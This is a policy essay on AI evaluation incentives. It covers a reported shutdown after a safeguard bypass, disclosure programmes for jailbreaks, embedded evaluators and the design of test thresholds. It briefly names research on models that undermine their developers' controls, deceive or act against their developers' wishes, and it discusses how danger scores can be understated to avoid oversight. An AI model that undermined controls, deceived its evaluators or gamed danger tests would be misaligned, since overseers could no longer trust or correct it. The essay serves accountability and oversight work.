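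Anthropic has since promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It made this promise in the same post that announced the end of the controls, so it's hard to say how voluntary the promise was, though the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. The promise should still help, because if testers find a bypass before launch, the company can fix it before any hospital is using the model.

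### What developers and researchers learn about reporting flaws

Amazon's researchers told the developer first, as security experts recommend. The finding still led to a worldwide shutdown, and an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Maldonado warns that companies may be less open about flaws if they expect openness to lead to recalls.

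With these stakes, a company now has a reason to keep quiet about a bypass in its own model and to call a cabinet secretary about one in a competitor's. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) describes Amazon as a competitor of Anthropic. Amazon was also an investor with at least $13 billion at stake, so it had a lot to lose from the shutdown, and nobody knows whether Jassy expected one. But the next person to make such a call may have simpler motives, so officials will have to judge the evidence without relying on the good faith of whoever brings it.

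Researchers can make a report much harder to misread by running the same requests on a few older public models and including the results. They should also report the number of attempts they made and the most difficult thing they got the model to do. Developers should record who contacted them, when, and with what evidence. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether the company refused to fix the problem, and a written request with a written answer would have prevented that disagreement.

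Anthropic has also opened a reporting programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Most AI companies exclude bypasses from their reporting programmes, so a researcher who finds one may have no official way to report it.

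### What the public record cannot settle

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction. These questions would suit almost any review of this kind.

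The public still can't answer most of these questions. Commerce has not officially released its June letter, and the text Bloomberg obtained contains no reasons. Neither Amazon's report nor the other five companies' findings are public. Commerce also restored access through private letters, so it's unclear whether the new filter, the promise of early access or something else changed its mind.

An independent team with Amazon's report and access to the models could probably find out within days whether the bypass reached Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. But testing could not show whether officials had intelligence that someone was about to use the bypass. Such intelligence would make the shutdown look much more reasonable, so the possibility that it existed is a good reason not to call the shutdown baseless. However, officials could raise the same possibility about any order they wanted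 to keep secret, so it can't count in the shutdown's favour by itself.

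## Changing who tests, who pays and what a result triggers

Outside evaluators usually test an AI model with its developer's permission, and the developer can choose someone else next time. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same power over their pollution auditors. In 2009, economists working with the state regulator began testing a way to reduce that power.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

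Under a 1996 court scheme, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, done by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the average fee was about 24,000 rupees, although proper measurements at a textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. On paper, an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could not serve the same factory more than three years in a row.

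The economists took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
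4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At factories under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same thing, only 41 percent were. The auditors' figures also bunched between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a factory looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean:

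| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, false reports of compliance fell from about 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

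Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. Without the risk of a back-check, a factory could still bribe an auditor paid from a central fund. Back-checks would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win their next contract. The package was also expensive, because the flat fee was almost double what factories had been paying and the back-checks cost extra.

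### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

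A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar conduct.

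The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The table compares the reformed audits with two of these arrangements. The details for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

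| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Who pays? | A central fund | METR's donors | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who decides on access? | The scheme sets the measurements | Anthropic | OpenAI |
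| Who publishes? | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR | Transluce, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who can redact? | Nobody | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

Both arrangements handle payment much better than Gujarat's old system did. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, and access to their models may matter to it more than money. An evaluator that loses access to the best models loses most of its work, so a company could pressure it without paying it.

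The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic. It points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR disclosed the ties, and it has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence on automated research, which would be hard to explain if its staff were protecting their friends.

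Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take back, which is harder to answer. Gujarat's regulator did have power over factories, and in the year before the experiment it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank.

The limits on publication also differ. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. Transluce can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it won't tell the public anything about internal-only models, which may be the most capable. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and Mowshowitz complains that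 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September.

OpenAI's first assessments mainly cover conduct, monitoring and safeguards. They may prove very useful, but a regulator should not treat them as a check on a hacking or biology score.

### How much of the Gujarat system could carry over

A government could pay evaluators from a levy on AI developers and choose the evaluator for each model. Choosing at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because only a handful of organisations can test a leading model well. Even so, a developer could no longer replace an evaluator for being too critical. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support and fund embedded evaluators. Its ideas may be good, but developers should not have the last word on the terms under which they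 are evaluated.

But a flat fee gives evaluators a reason to stop early, because they earn the same for three days' work as for three weeks'. In Gujarat, the back-checks and bonuses dealt with this. An AI version of the back-checks would have a second team repeat part of the work without knowing the original result.

Paying a bonus for accuracy would be harder. A college can measure the pollution in a factory's smoke, but two AI teams may agree because they used the same weak tools, and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to play safe. It would be better to hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only if nobody gets a much higher score from the same model with tools that existed at the time of the evaluation. Evaluators should also lose the bonus for exaggerating, or they'll have a reason to report danger whenever they are unsure.

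Government testers have no client to please, but if one agency does all the testing, outsiders may not notice its mistakes. Having a second organisation repeat some of its tests would help here too.

### Secret tasks and monitoring without stakes

Keeping tasks secret makes a test harder to game, but outsiders then can't check whether the answers are right or whether the tasks measure anything dangerous. In the invented example of a hacking test that stopped every command after 30 seconds, anyone who read the test's code might have spotted the problem. If the test were secret, the public would have to rely on insiders to spot it.

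The tasks are also hard to keep secret. When evaluators test a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read every task in its logs. The contract therefore has to specify who can see those logs, and the evaluators should assume that tasks become less secret with each use.

A testing body could replace some tasks every year and publish the old ones. Suppose it has 200 tasks and replaces 50. Outsiders can then check the 50 it publishes. The new tasks have to differ substantially from the published ones, unlike in Texas, which published its exam questions every year and then asked very similar ones. New tasks may also differ in difficulty. If the 50 replacements are 12 percentage points easier than the old ones, the total score rises by 3 points with no change in ability (50 ÷ 200 × 12). To measure a trend, the body should compare results only on the 150 tasks that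 both years share.

NAEP, the federal school test that exposed inflated gains in Texas, is a good model for this kind of monitoring. It tests a sample of pupils, and each answers only a small part of a large pool of questions. It reports results for the nation, the states and some large districts, but not for individual pupils or schools. A teacher therefore gains almost nothing by preparing a class for it.

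An AI equivalent would test the leading models, including those that companies use only internally, on fixed dates and publish the trend in each ability. No safeguard or delay would depend directly on the score. If official scores for hacking stayed flat while the monitoring scores rose, someone would need to explain the difference. All the models would need comparable tools. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, warns that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that better software around a weak model can let it beat a stronger one.

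The nearest thing so far is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside these companies, using each company's most capable internal models at the time. The pilot covered agents acting against their developers' wishes, so it does not replace monitoring of biology or hacking skills. But it shows that competing companies will let the same outside group examine their unreleased models.

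Monitoring an industry with so few companies can't be as free of stakes as NAEP. Readers would quickly work out which company made the best hacking model, even if the report left out its name. And nobody could responsibly ignore a result that suggested a model was ready to help people make biological weapons. As a sensible compromise, such a result could trigger a full evaluation by another team, and only that evaluation would count towards a decision. Developers would still have some reason to want a low monitoring score, but they would not control the tasks or how hard the testers tried.

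### What should follow from a score?

A developer can gain the most from a small distortion when a policy has a single threshold. Suppose a model's undistorted score on a danger test is 52. Under one policy, a score of 50 or more triggers requirements that cost the company 100 units. Under another, scores of 35, 45, 55 and 65 each trigger further requirements that cost 25 units.

| Score the company reports | Cost with one threshold | Cost with four steps |
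|---|---|---|
| 52, the honest score | 100 | 50 |
| 49 | 0 | 50 |
| 44 | 0 | 25 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 |

With one threshold, the company can escape all the requirements by hiding 3 points. With four steps, it would have to hide 18 points to do so, and hiding 3 would not spare it any of them. Large distortions are harder to produce by accident or mild neglect, and easier for a second team to detect.

The drawback of steps is that more models are close to one. If a model's true score is 47, its developer gains nothing by distorting the result under the single threshold, but would save 25 units by hiding 3 points under the stepped policy. Steps also require decisions about which safeguards belong at each level, and a company that has prepared only one set may find the smaller steps nearly as expensive as the big one.

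Another option is to require safeguards by default and let a company remove them only after ruling out the danger. A company that tests very little then has to keep its safeguards. If safeguards were required only for models shown to be dangerous, the cheapest course for a company would be to test very little.

However, the company still benefits just as much from a low score, because a low score now lets it remove the safeguards. The rule therefore has to define what counts as ruling out the danger, such as a serious attempt at elicitation by a team the company did not choose, or a lazy test would be enough. The default rule also burdens users, as people who asked Fable 5 about biology found, so default safeguards should have a set date for reviewing whether they are still justified.

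Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports that trigger no automatic consequence. This approach reduces the reward for a low score more than either of the changes above, but it also makes it less likely that anyone will act on a high score. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. To prevent this, it recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results.

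A board could require a company to respond when an evaluator disputes a safety claim. The company would have 14 days to withdraw the claim, add safeguards or explain in public why it is going ahead. Because this would not force the company to stop, it would have less reason to hide bad results, but managers would have to put their names to the decision. Companies would probably replace claims an evaluator can test, such as "the model cannot help a novice produce a known virus", with vaguer ones it cannot, such as "we have appropriate protections". The regulator or board should therefore write the list of claims.

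### Making it cheaper to report a bad result than to hide it

In the earlier example, declaring a threshold crossed cost a company 100 units and getting caught hiding it cost 200, so the company did better by hiding it unless the chance of getting caught was above 50 percent. Now suppose that companies that report promptly may keep serving existing customers while they add safeguards, which cuts the cost of declaring to 60. A company then does better by hiding the result only if the chance of getting caught is below 30 percent (60 ÷ 200). A 30 percent chance of catching a company is probably easier to achieve than a 50 percent chance.

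Credit of this kind should depend on the quality and speed of reports, not their number, or companies will send in trivial findings to look cooperative. It should also be temporary, because a company that kept the concession for a year without adding the safeguards would have found an easier way to cross the threshold.

Penalties have to be large to deter companies by themselves. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company would lose $100 million in sales by declaring a threshold crossed, and has a 10 percent chance of being caught hiding it, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. Damage to the company's reputation might make up some of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

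If regulators punished companies only for concealing known results, companies would also have a reason not to test thoroughly, because a team that never tries the model with good tools has nothing to conceal. Regulators should therefore set a minimum standard of testing and penalise companies that fall short of it, even if the score they report later turns out to be right.

A company's own staff are the people most likely to know which runs a report left out and who asked for the testing to stop. Anthropic already lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Staff should have the same protection when they talk to an outside evaluator. This matters under Apollo's agreement, for example, because OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the published report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other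 evidence.

Some reports will be mistaken, and some may come from people with a grudge or reveal details that would help an attacker. Those are reasons to send reports to officials who can check them in confidence, and to ask for logs and documents that existed before the complaint. A company can't easily shape a document it wrote before it knew anyone would ask for it. METR (2025) received internal documents of this kind, as well as written answers and interviews, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report.

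### A checklist for a regulator or board

In this invented case, a company tests a new model on 200 hacking tasks. The threshold for stricter safeguards is 50 percent, and preparing those safeguards would delay the release by six weeks. The model solves 46 percent. The company hires an outside firm, which repeats 30 of the tasks with the same tools and gets 47 percent. Management wants to release the model with ordinary safeguards.

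| Question | What the board finds | What it should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company say the score means? | That the model can't do serious harm, although the tasks tell it where each flaw is | A narrower claim, or tasks in which the model has to find the flaw |
| Who gains from a low score? | The company, and testers who own shares in it | Evidence from people with no stake in the release |
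| Who chose and pays the outside testers? | The company, on a contract up for renewal | A team that the board or regulator picks, with a fixed fee |
| How hard did the testers try? | Four days and one attempt per task, against a month on a commercial benchmark | Several attempts, better tools and a version without refusal training |
| Could the company have trained for the test? | Half the tasks are public | New tasks that the training team has not seen |
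| Could luck explain the result? | Yes, since the 95 percent range is about 39 to 53 | More tasks, or treating the model as not yet cleared |
| What happens if the result is unclear? | The policy doesn't say, so managers decide | Stricter safeguards until someone rules out the danger |
| How bad would each mistake be? | Managers have costed the delay but not an attack | A written ratio, agreed before the next score arrives |
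| What may the outside testers publish? | Only wording that the company approves | Narrow redactions, and the right to say whether they affect the conclusion |
| Did anyone disagree? | One tester objected to the short schedule, and the report leaves this out | The objection itself, and protection for the tester |
| When will someone check the decision? | No date | A review three months after release, with the test logs |

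The board should not accept the 46 percent as clearance. It could require the stricter safeguards for now and give a new team three weeks with 200 unseen tasks. Before the team starts, the board should write down which result would change its mind. If the team solves 86 tasks or fewer, the whole 95 percent range lies below the threshold, so luck is unlikely to explain the low score. The board could then allow ordinary safeguards, provided it is also satisfied that the team tried as hard as a serious attacker would. If the team solves 87 or more, the stricter safeguards stay and the company loses its six weeks.
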